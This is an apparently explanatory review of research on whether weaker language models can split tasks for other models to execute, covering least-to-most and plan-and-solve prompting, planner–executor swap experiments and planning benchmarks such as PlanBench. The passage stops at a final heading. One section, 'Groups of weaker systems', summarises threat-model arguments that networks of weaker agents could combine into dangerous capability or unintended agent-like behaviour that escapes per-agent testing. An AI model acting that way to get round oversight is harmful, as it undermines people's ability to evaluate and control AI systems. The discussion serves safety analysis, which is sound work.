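# Can weaker language models plan how to split a task, or only carry out the parts they are given?

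## What does it mean for a model to plan a split, and how can that be tested apart from doing the steps?

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage one small piece at a time. It can answer questions, write programs and, with suitable software, work through long tasks by searching, reading, running code and using the results. Long tasks can go wrong at many points, so developers often have a model divide them into smaller tasks first. Researchers call this planning, decomposition or delegation, depending on the field.

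Planning produces a split, which is a set of subtasks, with their order and dependencies, that should add up to the original task. The model that writes the split is the planner, and the model that carries out a subtask is the executor. *Divide-or-Conquer?* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) points out that one model usually does both jobs, with no visible boundary between them. The jobs can also be separated, an idea older than language models. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of AI systems on long tasks, traces it back to learning systems in which a manager set subgoals for workers. Separating the roles lets a developer use a cheap model for one and an expensive model for the other, so it makes sense to ask whether a weaker model can plan or only execute.

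### What a split requires

Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference between planning and executing with the question "who is older, Messi or Ronaldo?" A planner can split it into "how old is Messi?", "how old is Ronaldo?" and "who is older?". Writing these questions requires understanding that "older" compares two ages, but it doesn't require knowing who either man is. Answering them does require knowledge, which the executor must have in memory or be able to look up. Wu and colleagues therefore guess that a small model, which has room for fewer facts, should be easier to turn into a good planner than into a good executor.

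The Messi question is very easy to split. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, discussed below, prescribes one pattern for every comparison question of this type (look up A, look up B, compare), and a model could follow it with very little understanding. Other tasks have no such template. To split "find out why this program crashes once a week", for example, a planner needs some idea of what makes programs crash.

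Cai, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Think Big, Search Small*, start from nearly the opposite assumption to Wu and colleagues. They study systems that answer questions by searching documents, and they hold that the planner needs broad world knowledge while the executor needs only a narrow skill that a compact model could learn. The two positions probably conflict less than they seem to, because which role needs the knowledge depends on where the facts are. Wu and colleagues have in mind an executor that draws on facts it has memorised. Cai and colleagues give theirs a search tool, so the documents supply the facts and the executor mostly has to read them.

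A split is usable if doing every subtask correctly yields a correct result for the whole task. Many splits look reasonable but fail this test. In one of Wu and colleagues' test questions, the task is to find, from a report of an American football game, how many field goals both teams kicked in the first half. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, split this into finding each team's first-half field goals and adding them. Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, split it into finding which teams played, what the scores were during the game and who led at the end. An executor could do all three of Vicuna's subtasks correctly and still not have the field goal count.

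That definition counts a split as usable even if the planner returns the whole task as a single subtask. GPT-3.5 did a milder version of this when asked when the longest bridge in the world opened. It produced one subquestion about the bridge's name and a second that repeated the original question. The subtasks must therefore also be small enough for the executor, and a split that suits a strong executor may leave a weak one with steps it cannot do. Splitting the task further makes each step easier but adds more steps, each with its own chance of failure.

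Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a project on building difficult reasoning from small contributions by agents who do not see the big picture, uses a thought experiment to show what splitting might achieve. A person has 15 minutes at a computer to answer a question, and can delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of themselves, each with 15 minutes of its own. That person can answer more questions than they could alone. Each copy can then be given 100 copies, and so on, and Ought asks which tasks, if any, would stay out of reach. The copies are only as capable as the person delegating, so the whole gain must come from delegation, and a person who cannot do the task alone must still be able to split it into parts that the copies can do. Ought's tutorial uses "recipe" to mean a program that describes how to break down a task. If a human writes the recipe, the human has done the planning, and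 the system's success is evidence only of how well models carry out the parts they are given.

### Planning once or planning as you go

In static planning, the planner writes the whole split before any subtask is carried out. In interleaved planning, it chooses each subtask after seeing the results of earlier ones. Chen and colleagues argue that the better choice depends on how predictable the environment is, because a plan written at the start works only if conditions haven't changed by the time the executor reaches the later steps. They add that nobody has yet tested this claim cleanly. They also report an experiment on tool-calling tasks over data, in which planning everything first and replanning only when needed was as accurate as step-by-step planning and used a third to a half as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write).

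Wu and colleagues compared the static and interleaved versions with GPT-3.5 in both roles. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the static version scored 65.1% and the interleaved one 62.9%. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each combine two simpler ones, the scores were 54.4% and 53.6%, a difference of one question. These scores are weak evidence about which version is more accurate, but the interleaved version clearly used more tokens, about four times as many on Bamboogle and over twice as many on GSM8K.

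Static plans also make planning easier to measure. The split is written out in full before execution starts, so an experimenter can read it, grade it, or give it to several different executors. With interleaved planning, the executor's mistakes affect the next planning step, so the planner's apparent skill depends partly on the executor.

An orchestrator is a planner that writes subtasks, assigns each one to a model or tool, and decides what information that model or tool receives. These models and tools are its workers, and they are often stronger than the orchestrator.

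### Weaker than what?

Papers use "weaker" in at least four senses. A weaker model may have fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network (Qwen3-1.7B has 1.7 billion and Vicuna-13B has 13 billion). It may come from an older generation. It may score lower on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. Or it may be weaker than the workers it directs, however it compares with other models.

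A model can be weaker in one of these senses but not in another, especially when the models compared come from different years. GPT-3.5 was the strong planner in Wu and colleagues' main comparison, and they put its size at 175 billion parameters, which they call a vague estimate. A small model of 2026 may outdo a large one of 2023, so the strong planner in one paper may be weaker, in every sense except size, than the weak planner in a paper two years later. A finding that "the weaker planner did worse" therefore describes a gap between two named models, not a size or level of skill below which models cannot plan.

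Training can also make a generally weak model good at splitting tasks. One method is distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Another is outcome-reward training, a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which the reward depends on whether the final result is right. A small model that plans well after such training is evidence of what small models can learn, but much weaker evidence of how a small model without that training plans when asked.

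### Groups of weaker systems

The question also matters in arguments about where dangerous AI capability could come from. A group of weaker models might do what one strong system does if they can both split a task and carry out the parts, but if the split needs a strong model, the group still depends on one, or on a human planner. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that broad competence, in companies and in AI alike, comes from systems that coordinate narrower ones, and that managing a set of tasks overlaps only a little with the knowledge inside those tasks. Coordination is then a separate skill, though how capable the coordinator has to be remains open. Drexler thought that such collections of AI services would avoid some of the dangers of a single powerful agent, but warned that services coupled together might develop unintended, agent-like behaviour. *Distributional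 AGI Safety* (2025) suggests that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task that humans routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it but have complementary skills. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes a similar suggestion about agents that are already general, which might together far exceed the sum of their parts by delegating and decomposing tasks. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), a theoretical treatment of populations of agents, addresses weak members most directly. In its theory, an operator can tip a group into coordinated behaviour by improving only the routing and protocols between agents, so tests of each agent alone would miss the change. However, cruder agents can sustain fewer stable roles, "a coder and a reviewer, not an organization". These are all arguments about what could happen,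 and they depend largely on how well a weaker model can split a task.

### Testing the planner apart from the executor

The direct way to test planning apart from execution is to grade the plan without carrying it out. This works where the task has a formal description that a program can check. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of 1,040 problems in eight types, such as which actions are possible now, what state an action leads to, and which conditions every successful plan must pass through. A symbolic checker, which applies the task's formal rules, marked each answer. Statistical analysis of the results suggests that "planning" here covers two separate abilities. One is working out what a single action requires and does, and the other is seeing which goals are reachable and what any route to them must include. Strength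 in one did not make up for weakness in the other, so a model could plan well on tasks that mostly need the first ability and poorly on others.

Most real tasks have no formal description, so researchers have to judge a split by its results. But the final score measures the whole system. A wrong answer may come from a bad split or from a good split carried out badly.

The usual way to test planning separately from execution is a swap experiment, which changes the model in one role and holds the other roles fixed. In Cai and colleagues' study, for example, a main agent (the planner) divides a question into sub-queries, sub-agents (the executors) search for the answers, and a separate model writes the final answer from their reports. One series of runs keeps Qwen3-1.7B as the executor and increases the size of the planner. Another keeps DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much more capable model, as the planner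 and increases the size of the executor. The answer writer is always Qwen3-32B, and the document collection, prompts and search budgets stay the same. Accuracy rose faster in the first series than in the second, which means that the planner's role is what limits the system. A swap can also involve much less than a whole plan. In a test from *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026), a larger model supplied a single guiding token at the start of each reasoning step and a smaller model wrote the rest.

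Changing one role at a time doesn't show the interaction between them, which is how much the gain from a better planner depends on the executor. A full two-by-two design does, because it tests a weak and a strong planner, each with both a weak and a strong executor. It also gives two main effects, which are the average gain from a better planner across both executors and the average gain from a better executor across both planners. Wu and colleagues ran such a grid with GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, and found that a weak planner generally reduced performance more when the executor was strong.

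Cai and colleagues' two series never pair a weak planner with a strong executor. They can locate the bottleneck within the combinations tested, but they cannot show whether a strong executor would make up for a poor plan. That pairing matters most to anyone who wants a small, cheap model to direct large ones.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers help here. Let u be the chance that the planner produces a usable split, p the chance that the executor does any one step right, and k the number of steps. Then the chance of success on the whole task is

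u × p^k.

In this example, a weak planner has u = 0.6 and a strong one has u = 0.9, while a weak executor has p = 0.98 and a strong one has p = 0.995. The four combinations give the following results.

| Planner and executor | 5 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weak planner, weak executor | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Strong planner, weak executor | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Weak planner, strong executor | 0.59 | 0.47 |
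| Strong planner, strong executor | 0.88 | 0.70 |

In the top row, with five steps, the better planner raises success from 0.54 to 0.81, while the better executor raises it only to 0.59. With fifty steps, the better planner raises it from 0.22 to 0.33 and the better executor to 0.47. The models are the same, but the role that limits success changes from planning to execution as the task gets longer. An executor that fails on 2% of steps looks nearly perfect on a short task, but it completes fifty steps without an error only about 36% of the time. With these numbers, the better executor starts to help more than the better planner at about 27 steps.

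The table also shows an interaction between planner and executor. At fifty steps, a better planner adds 0.11 to the chance of success with the weak executor and 0.23 with the strong one. The formula doesn't assume that strong models work better together. It multiplies the two chances, so the better planner raises success by half with either executor, and that gain is larger with the strong executor because success starts higher. At least part of the interaction Wu and colleagues found looks like this. On Bamboogle, GPT-3.5's splits beat Vicuna's by 5.6 points with the strong executor and 3.2 points with the weak one, but the ratio of the two planners' scores is about 1.11 with both executors. The similarity in ratios could be due to chance, since the test has only 125 questions.

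The formula makes the strong assumptions that steps succeed or fail independently, that nobody repairs a failed step, and that one failed step makes the whole task fail. Repair would raise success most on long tasks, where there is more to repair. The most important assumption, though, is that u stays the same however long the plan is. If plans instead go wrong at a constant rate per step, a planner with u = 0.6 at five steps has 0.6^10, or about 0.006, at fifty, while the better planner has about 0.35. The planner then limits the long task too, and the flip never happens. Results on short questions can't show which assumption about u is right, and much of the evidence concerns short questions. Wu and colleagues' prompt, for example, allowed at most three subquestions.

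### What can spoil a swap

An executor may repair a bad plan or ignore it. In Wu and colleagues' set-up, the executor receives the original question along with the subquestions, so a capable executor can ignore the split and answer directly. Their results are consistent with this. When GPT-4 was the executor, replacing GPT-3.5's splits with Vicuna's lowered the GSM8K score only from 90.5 to 88.5. GPT-4 may hardly have needed a plan, so these two scores alone can't show that Vicuna plans nearly as well as GPT-3.5. Running the executor without a plan gives a baseline for measuring how much each plan helps.

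Another control is to hide the original question from the executor. Cai and colleagues give each executor only its own sub-query. The executor then can't use the original question to make up for a bad plan, but this also changes what counts as a good plan, since every sub-query must make sense alone. An executor that had not seen the two ages could not answer "Who is older?" from the Messi split. In their system, the answer writer makes the final comparison. It sees the original question and is far larger than the 1.7-billion-parameter executor, so it may still make up for some flaws in the plan.

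The opposite problem is a planner that solves the task while planning it and leaks the answer into the subtasks. A model that knows both birthdays could write "confirm that Ronaldo, born in 1985, is older than Messi, born in 1987". The executor then only has to agree, and the planner gets credit for a good split when it contributed knowledge instead. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), a study of planning for tool calls, guards against this in its reference plans by giving the annotator the correct answer but forbidding any mention or hint of it in the subtasks. Cai and colleagues hide the planner's reasoning from the answer writer, but the answer writer still sees the sub-queries, and a well-informed planner can put a lot of information in those. Strong models know more answers, so leakage tends to exaggerate the advantage of a strong planner. It helps to report how well each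 planner answers the same questions alone.

Cai and colleagues attribute differences between planners to the quality of their decomposition, but the main agent in their system also reads the returned reports, fits them into its plan and decides when to stop searching. A stronger model may therefore split the task no better but detect useless reports sooner. An orchestrator also chooses the workers, and a good choice can make up for a poorly defined subtask. An experimenter can isolate the splitting by having each planner write a static plan and giving every plan to the same workers and the same merging step, although this rules out interleaved planning.

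A test that swaps one planner for another should keep the surrounding software the same, or it will measure the effects of both changes together. Chen and colleagues call this software the harness: the control loop, tools, memory and retry rules that let a model act over many steps. They report that the harness often limits the length of task a system can finish more than the model does. Even a fixed harness can favour the stronger model if its developers tuned the prompts on that model. The weaker model may then fail to follow the required format, so its plan is never tested.

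## Can weaker models split a problem when they are only prompted to?

The easiest way to get a model to split a problem is to ask it to in the prompt, the text it receives before it starts writing. Prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it shows what the model can already do. Researchers proposed the best-known methods for prompting a split in 2022 and 2023 and compared them with chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before its answer. Some chain-of-thought prompts contain a few solved problems with their reasoning, and others just add "Let's think step by step". A model that reasons this way already divides the problem to some extent, so the comparison shows what a separate, written split adds.

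### Least-to-most prompting

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) introduced a two-stage method. In the first stage, the model receives several examples of problems that people have split into subproblems, then lists the subproblems of a new problem. In the second, software gives the model these subproblems one at a time, along with some solved examples and the answers so far. The original problem comes last, so the model can use all the earlier answers to solve it. The same model writes the plan and carries it out, and the plan is fixed before solving begins.

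One test was SCAN, a benchmark of artificial commands that a model must translate into sequences of actions. For example, the command "look around right thrice and walk" is split into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk". "Look right" means one right turn and one look. "Around" means doing that four times, and "thrice" repeats the result three times, which makes twelve turn-and-look pairs. Adding the walk gives a sequence of 25 actions. Each step is simple, but a model that writes the whole sequence at once can easily get the number of repeats wrong.

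That command is one of the examples in the splitting prompt, so a person split it. The model had to split the test commands itself, by following the pattern. The chain-of-thought prompt used the same 14 translation examples and left out only the splitting stage, so comparing the two methods is a fairly clean test of what splitting adds.

In a second test, models had to join the last letters of the words in a list. The subproblems are progressively longer lists. For "worm, jackson, widow, car", the model first solves "worm, jackson" (mn), then adds "widow" (mnw) and then "car" (mnwr). The table shows accuracy in percent for three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, from strongest to weakest by score.

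| Model | SCAN, chain-of-thought | SCAN, least-to-most | 12 words, chain-of-thought | 12 words, least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 16.2 | 99.7 | 37.4 | 76.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 14.0 | 66.0 |
| code-davinci-001 | 0.0 | 60.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

On SCAN, the weakest model given examples of how to split the task did far better than the strongest model without them, so a weaker model can make good use of a pattern it has been shown. On the 12-word lists, however, the same method barely helped the weakest model. The scores for text-davinci-002 come from samples of 100 items.

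These scores combine planning and execution, but some of the errors can be traced to one or the other. Zhou and colleagues separately checked how text-davinci-002 split word lists. After two short examples, it split every list correctly, up to 12 words. Its final answers for 12-word lists were wrong about a third of the time, so those errors came from carrying out the steps. On SCAN, the strongest model failed on only 13 test commands, and the errors were all in translating or joining the parts. In one case it correctly worked out that "run around right" means four turn-and-run pairs, but then wrote nine pairs for "thrice" instead of twelve.

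The paper reports no separate check of the splits made by code-davinci-001, the weakest model. Its scores roughly fit the formula u × p^k if its splits were perfect (u = 1) and it had the same chance, p, of getting each step right. A list takes one fewer step than it has words, so the model's scores of 19.6% on four words, 4.0% on eight and 0.1% on twelve imply a success rate per step of about 0.58, 0.63 and 0.53. The strongest model's rate is about 0.98. A weak executor with a good plan would therefore produce roughly this drop in scores, but so would a weak planner that made mistakes in the sublists at a steady rate.

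School mathematics was a harder test of splitting, because the problems don't share one pattern. On GSM8K, least-to-most prompting scored 62.4% and chain-of-thought 60.9%, each with a single worked example that took two steps. Least-to-most was slightly worse on two-step problems (74.5% against 76.7%) and better on those that needed at least five (45.2% against 39.1%). When the researchers used several examples from GSM8K's training problems, least-to-most lost its overall advantage, scoring 68.0% against 68.6% for chain-of-thought. They tested only code-davinci-002 on GSM8K, so these results don't show how weaker models would perform.

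They did test three models on DROP, a set of questions that require arithmetic on facts in a passage. Text-davinci-002 consistently scored below code-davinci-002. On passages about American football, splitting the problem raised code-davinci-002's score by 13.9 points over chain-of-thought and that of a model with 540 billion parameters by 2.6. On other passages, code-davinci-002 gained 7.7 points and the 540-billion-parameter model gained 15.4. In both cases, the model with the lower chain-of-thought score gained more, perhaps because it had more room to improve.

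### How much of the split did people write?

Zhou and colleagues observed that almost every GSM8K problem their method failed on became solvable when a person supplied the right split. This suggests that the model could do the individual steps but was weak at planning. However, the observation is a remark rather than a measured result. A person who splits a maths problem well has also usually worked out how to solve it, so the wording of the subproblems can reveal much of the solution, which is the leakage problem again. Zhou and colleagues more or less concede this when they say that breaking a problem into solvable parts amounts to solving it. If that's true of mathematics, most of the difficulty there is in planning, and the idea that a planner needs less ability than an executor looks much less plausible than it did for the question about Messi and Ronaldo.

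People also help split the task when they write the examples. The eight SCAN examples show how to split commands in a small artificial language with regular rules. For the word lists, the rule is to add one word at a time, and a few lines of ordinary code could apply it. A model that follows such a pattern on a longer input deserves some credit for generalising it, but a person found the pattern and so wrote most of what Ought calls the recipe.

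The results fit this reading. Adding the splitting stage raised the strongest model's score by over 80 points on SCAN, where the examples show nearly everything a planner needs. It raised the score by 1.5 points on GSM8K, where the prompt has one example, about apples, and the model has to do most of the planning. Zhou and colleagues attribute the SCAN and last-letter results to how easy those tasks are to split. They also found that splitting examples transfer poorly between kinds of task. A prompt that shows how to divide maths problems did not help a model divide "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", so someone has to write new examples for each kind.

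The survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) describes a hybrid approach, popular in later systems, in which people write the outline and the model fills in the detail. It also lists two typical faults when models split tasks themselves: leaving out necessary subtasks and adding irrelevant ones.

### Asking for a plan without examples

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, removed the examples. They prompted the model to understand the problem, devise a plan, and then carry it out step by step. The model does all this in one continuous answer. Any split comes from the model itself, so this tests unaided planning better than least-to-most prompting does.

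With text-davinci-003, another GPT-3 model, the average score on six sets of arithmetic problems rose from 70.4% with "Let's think step by step" to 72.9% with the planning prompt. It reached 76.7% with a longer version that also tells the model to pick out the relevant quantities, work out intermediate results and calculate carefully. More than half of the total gain therefore came with the added instructions, which are mostly about execution. The plan still seems to matter, because a prompt that asked for the quantities but not a plan lowered the GSM8K score from 56.4% to 50.5%.

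Rewording the prompt had effects of a similar size. On AQuA, a set of 254 algebra questions, three versions of the longer prompt with nearly the same content scored 42.9%, 43.7% and 46.0%, and the main results use the highest-scoring version. A gain of two or three points from a planning prompt is hard to interpret because changing a few words can shift the score by as much.

Wang and colleagues also sorted the errors on 100 GSM8K problems by type.

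| Prompt | Wrong answers | Calculation | Missing step | Misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 46 | 7 | 12 | 27 |
| Plan-and-solve | 43 | 7 | 10 | 26 |
| Plan-and-solve, longer version | 39 | 5 | 7 | 27 |

A plan should mainly prevent missing steps. These fell from 12 to 10, but a drop that small could easily be chance. The prompt helped least with misunderstandings, which were by far this model's most common error and hardly changed. This would be expected if the model plans from its own reading of the problem, because a model that misreads the question will write a plan for the wrong question.

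In another sample, 90 of 100 answers contained a plan, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign of strong planning ability in recent models. This count shows that the model could produce something in the form of a plan when asked, but not whether the plans split the problems in a usable way. The main experiments also used only one model, so they can't show how the effect changes with model strength.

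### Knowing the parts and failing the whole

Some failures suggest that a model lacks only the step of dividing a question and combining the answers. *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measures such failures with the compositionality gap, which is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose parts it answers correctly. For example, a model might give the right dates for the invention of the telephone and the first flight but answer wrongly when asked which came first.

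Their remedy, self-ask, uses examples in which the model writes a follow-up question, answers it, and continues until it can answer the original question. This is interleaved planning, and the examples again show the model how to split the question. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes studies of models' internals, which found that a model often retrieves the intermediate fact correctly, but its later layers don't use it. Writing out the subquestion and its answer may help because the model can then read the fact back as part of the text.

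Press and colleagues found that the gap between answering questions about single facts and answering questions that chain them did not shrink quickly with model size, according to *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026). If it had, larger models would need less help with splitting. That paper's own experiments agree with this finding. Models trained on single facts answered questions about those facts almost perfectly, but stayed at chance on questions that chained two or three of them, whatever the model's size. The authors attribute this failure to what the models saw in their original training rather than a lack of capacity.

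In tests of newer models, larger ones did somewhat better. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found that the gap fell from 72% in the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% in the one with 405 billion. In OLMo 2, it fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. The gains got smaller as the models grew. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, did better. The gap fell from 41% to 31% with DeepSeek's reasoning model and from 49% to 18% with OpenAI's o4-mini, probably because these models write out intermediate steps without being told to, which is much of what self-ask was meant to achieve.

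The measure has a flaw that matters especially for weaker models. *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that a model may answer a subquestion correctly once without reliably knowing the fact. Suppose a model retrieves each of two facts correctly on 80% of attempts, independently each time. Even after answering both subquestions correctly, it will retrieve both facts again only 64% of the time, so it will show a gap of about 36% even if it never fails to combine them. Smaller models probably have less stable knowledge, so their gaps would overstate their difficulty with splitting. The paper therefore tests first whether the model answers consistently when the question is reworded. Some failures remain after this check, so unstable knowledge doesn't explain the whole gap.

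### Tests on newer models

The early prompting results don't fully carry over to later models. In *Select-Then-Decompose*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several methods using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Plan-and-solve scored slightly below chain-of-thought on every benchmark, including GSM8K (92.1% against 93.5%) and MATH, a set of competition problems (49.4% against 50.1%). They suggest that both methods do well on GSM8K because the model's later training included similar patterns. If so, such a model already lays out its steps, and asking it for a plan adds little.

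Planning in a separate stage, then calling the model again for the subtasks, helped on some tasks. One such method, which records which subtasks depend on which, scored 64.3% on writing a story that contained the answers to five trivia questions, compared with 49.6% for chain-of-thought. It gained only about two points on HotpotQA, where questions combine facts from different documents, and did worse than chain-of-thought on GSM8K and MATH. It also used at least four times as many tokens as single-call methods.

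Liu and colleagues therefore had the model choose a method for each problem and try another if it had low confidence in the answer. The methods that separate planning from execution produced only about 15% of the final answers. Deciding whether a problem needs an explicit split is itself part of planning, and the authors warn that a relatively weak model may choose badly because only a prompt guides the choice.

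*Select-Then-Decompose* also tests every pairing of planner and executor on MATH, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The published version gives these accuracies, in percent.

| Planner | 1.5B executor | 7B executor | 14B executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 12.7 | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| 7B | 15.0 | 39.2 | 43.1 |
| 14B | 17.9 | 44.3 | 53.2 |

Replacing the smallest executor with the largest roughly triples the score, whichever planner writes the split, while replacing the smallest planner with the largest raises it by 27% to 40%. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should put their resources into the executor and that a planner needs only a basic ability to follow instructions. The results support the first recommendation well for these models on this benchmark, but the claim about planners seems too strong, because replacing the 14B planner with the 1.5B one lowers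 the 14B executor's score by 14.6 points. In none of these runs does the executor work without a plan, so they don't show whether the smallest planner's splits helped or hurt the 14B executor.

Part of a small planner's trouble may come from formatting the plan rather than choosing subtasks. In a related test, maths-specialised versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters struggled to write plans in the required format. Versions trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did much better. At 14 billion parameters, however, the version trained on R1's outputs produced more invalid plans than the ordinary version. Following a format and reasoning well are evidently different skills, and a planner in this set-up needs both.

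The same mathematics models did well as executors. When the ordinary 14B model wrote the plans, the 7B mathematics model scored 52.6% carrying them out, close to the 14B model's own 53.2%. The 1.5B mathematics model scored 40.5%, far above the general-purpose 1.5B model's 17.9%. The mathematics models could carry out another model's plan but had trouble writing one that the software could use, perhaps because of their narrow training rather than their size.

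A better split format might not be enough on harder problems. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) tested a version of plan-and-solve with separately trained planning and execution components, rather than prompting alone. This version still scored lower than the authors' own method with all three underlying models, and the gap was largest on competition mathematics and advanced science questions. The authors observed that the plans often depended on every subtask succeeding, so early errors spread, and that executors sometimes departed from the plan. The authors had an incentive to favour their own method, but the weakness they describe affects any static plan, including those from least-to-most prompting.

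## What do planning benchmarks show about models of different strength?

In most of the prompting experiments, the score depended on both how the task was split and how well the model carried out the steps. Planning benchmarks score only the plan. A model writes a complete plan for a problem with formal rules, and a program checks whether it would succeed. This lets researchers compare weak and strong planners directly, although these plans are lists of small actions rather than subtasks for another model.

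### How a program checks a plan

A classical planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. In Blocksworld, a standard example, one hand moves blocks on a table. The hand can pick up a block from the table only if the hand is empty and nothing is on the block. Afterwards, the hand holds the block and is no longer empty. The other actions are putting a block down on the table, stacking it on another block, and unstacking it.

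Suppose there are three blocks. C sits on A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B.

To check a plan, a program starts from the initial state and goes through the actions in order. If an action's preconditions hold, the program applies its effects and moves on to the next one. It rejects the plan if any precondition fails or if the goal isn't true at the end, but not for including unnecessary moves.

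This small problem also shows how a reasonable split can fail. The goal has two parts, "A on B" and "B on C", which look like natural subtasks. If the executor puts A on B first, it can't move B onto C without taking A off again. If it puts B on C first, while C is still on A, A ends up at the bottom of the tower. Neither order works, so the planner has to notice that the parts interfere and add a subtask that the goal doesn't mention, moving C to the table.

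### PlanBench and the claim that language models can't plan

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tests language models on problems like this. The prompt explains the rules in English, gives one solved example and sets a new problem. Of 600 Blocksworld problems, GPT-4 wrote a valid plan for 34.3%, while text-davinci-002, the older GPT-3 model from the word-list experiments, did so for 6.8%.

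The older model's scores on the benchmark's easier tasks varied widely. When the new problem was the example with its goals reordered, so that copying the plan was enough, it scored 77.8%, about the same as GPT-4. When it had to work out the state that a given sequence of actions would produce, it scored 0.6%, against GPT-4's 31.8%. So it was at least as far behind GPT-4 at predicting the result of a given plan as at writing its own.

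Valmeekam and colleagues also made disguised versions of the problems. In one, "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". The prompt still states every precondition and effect, so the logical problem is identical, and the disguise makes no difference to a conventional planning program. GPT-4's score fell to 4.3% and the older model's to 2.3%. With random strings as names, GPT-4 scored 2% and the older model 1%. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the original scores probably came from matching familiar patterns rather than reasoning.

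The drop shows that both models relied heavily on familiar words. It is weaker evidence that they did no planning on the ordinary version, since misleading names would probably slow a person down too. The disguise also cut GPT-4's lead from over 27 points to two, so much of its advantage in planning seems to have depended on the familiar wording.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) used such results to argue, in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, that language models cannot plan by themselves but can usefully propose plans for an external program to check. They reported that the choice of model made little difference. That was true on disguised Blocksworld, where none of six models from 2023 and 2024 scored above 4.3%. On ordinary Blocksworld, however, when the prompt contained no solved example, scores ranged from 0.5% for Gemini Pro to 59.3% for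 Claude 3 Opus. Which model looked like the better planner, and by how much, also depended partly on the prompt. Without a solved example, Llama 3 70B scored 34.2%, almost level with GPT-4o at 35.5%, but adding one lowered Llama's score to 12.6% and GPT-4o's only to 28.3%.

Kambhampati and colleagues also argued on theoretical grounds that a model that answers directly can't be reasoning its way through problems that need a lot of computation, because it takes the same amount of time to produce each token however hard the problem is. This argument is weaker for a model that can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers.

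### What changed with reasoning models

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models consistently did much better than ordinary ones on both plain and disguised Blocksworld. QwQ-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, did very well on both, typically using 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a disguised problem. Other open reasoning models of moderate size had limited success, and those distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model did particularly badly on the disguised version. QwQ-32B's results show that a moderate-sized model can handle disguised problems, but distillation from a strong reasoning model doesn't guarantee this ability.

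*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) responds most directly to the claim, and its results include models released in 2026. It uses 360 newly generated problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld, parcel transport and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps, compared with at most five blocks and 16 steps in PlanBench. Each model had one attempt and no tools, while the conventional planning programs had 30 minutes per problem. The table shows how many problems each solved.

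| Model or program | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |

The strongest language models can now plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more ordinary problems than Scorpion Maidu, a competition-winning planner, and nearly as many when the names were random. In its written reasoning, it often recognised a renamed domain from its structure, so memory of similar problems may have helped. But Corrêa and colleagues found no such recognition in four of the eight domains, where it solved 141 problems with ordinary names and only seven fewer with random ones.

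For weaker models, the earlier conclusion still looks about right on problems this hard. GPT-4.1 solved 20 problems with ordinary names, but none of them when the names were random. A model's overall score doesn't fully predict how much it relies on names, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 solved similar numbers of ordinary problems, but random names reduced Gemini's successes by 12% and DeepSeek-R1's by 41%. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so even a very large model can depend heavily on familiar wording. The weak models in this comparison are mostly old, so it provides little evidence about how a small recent model would do.

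### Small and large models on the same problems

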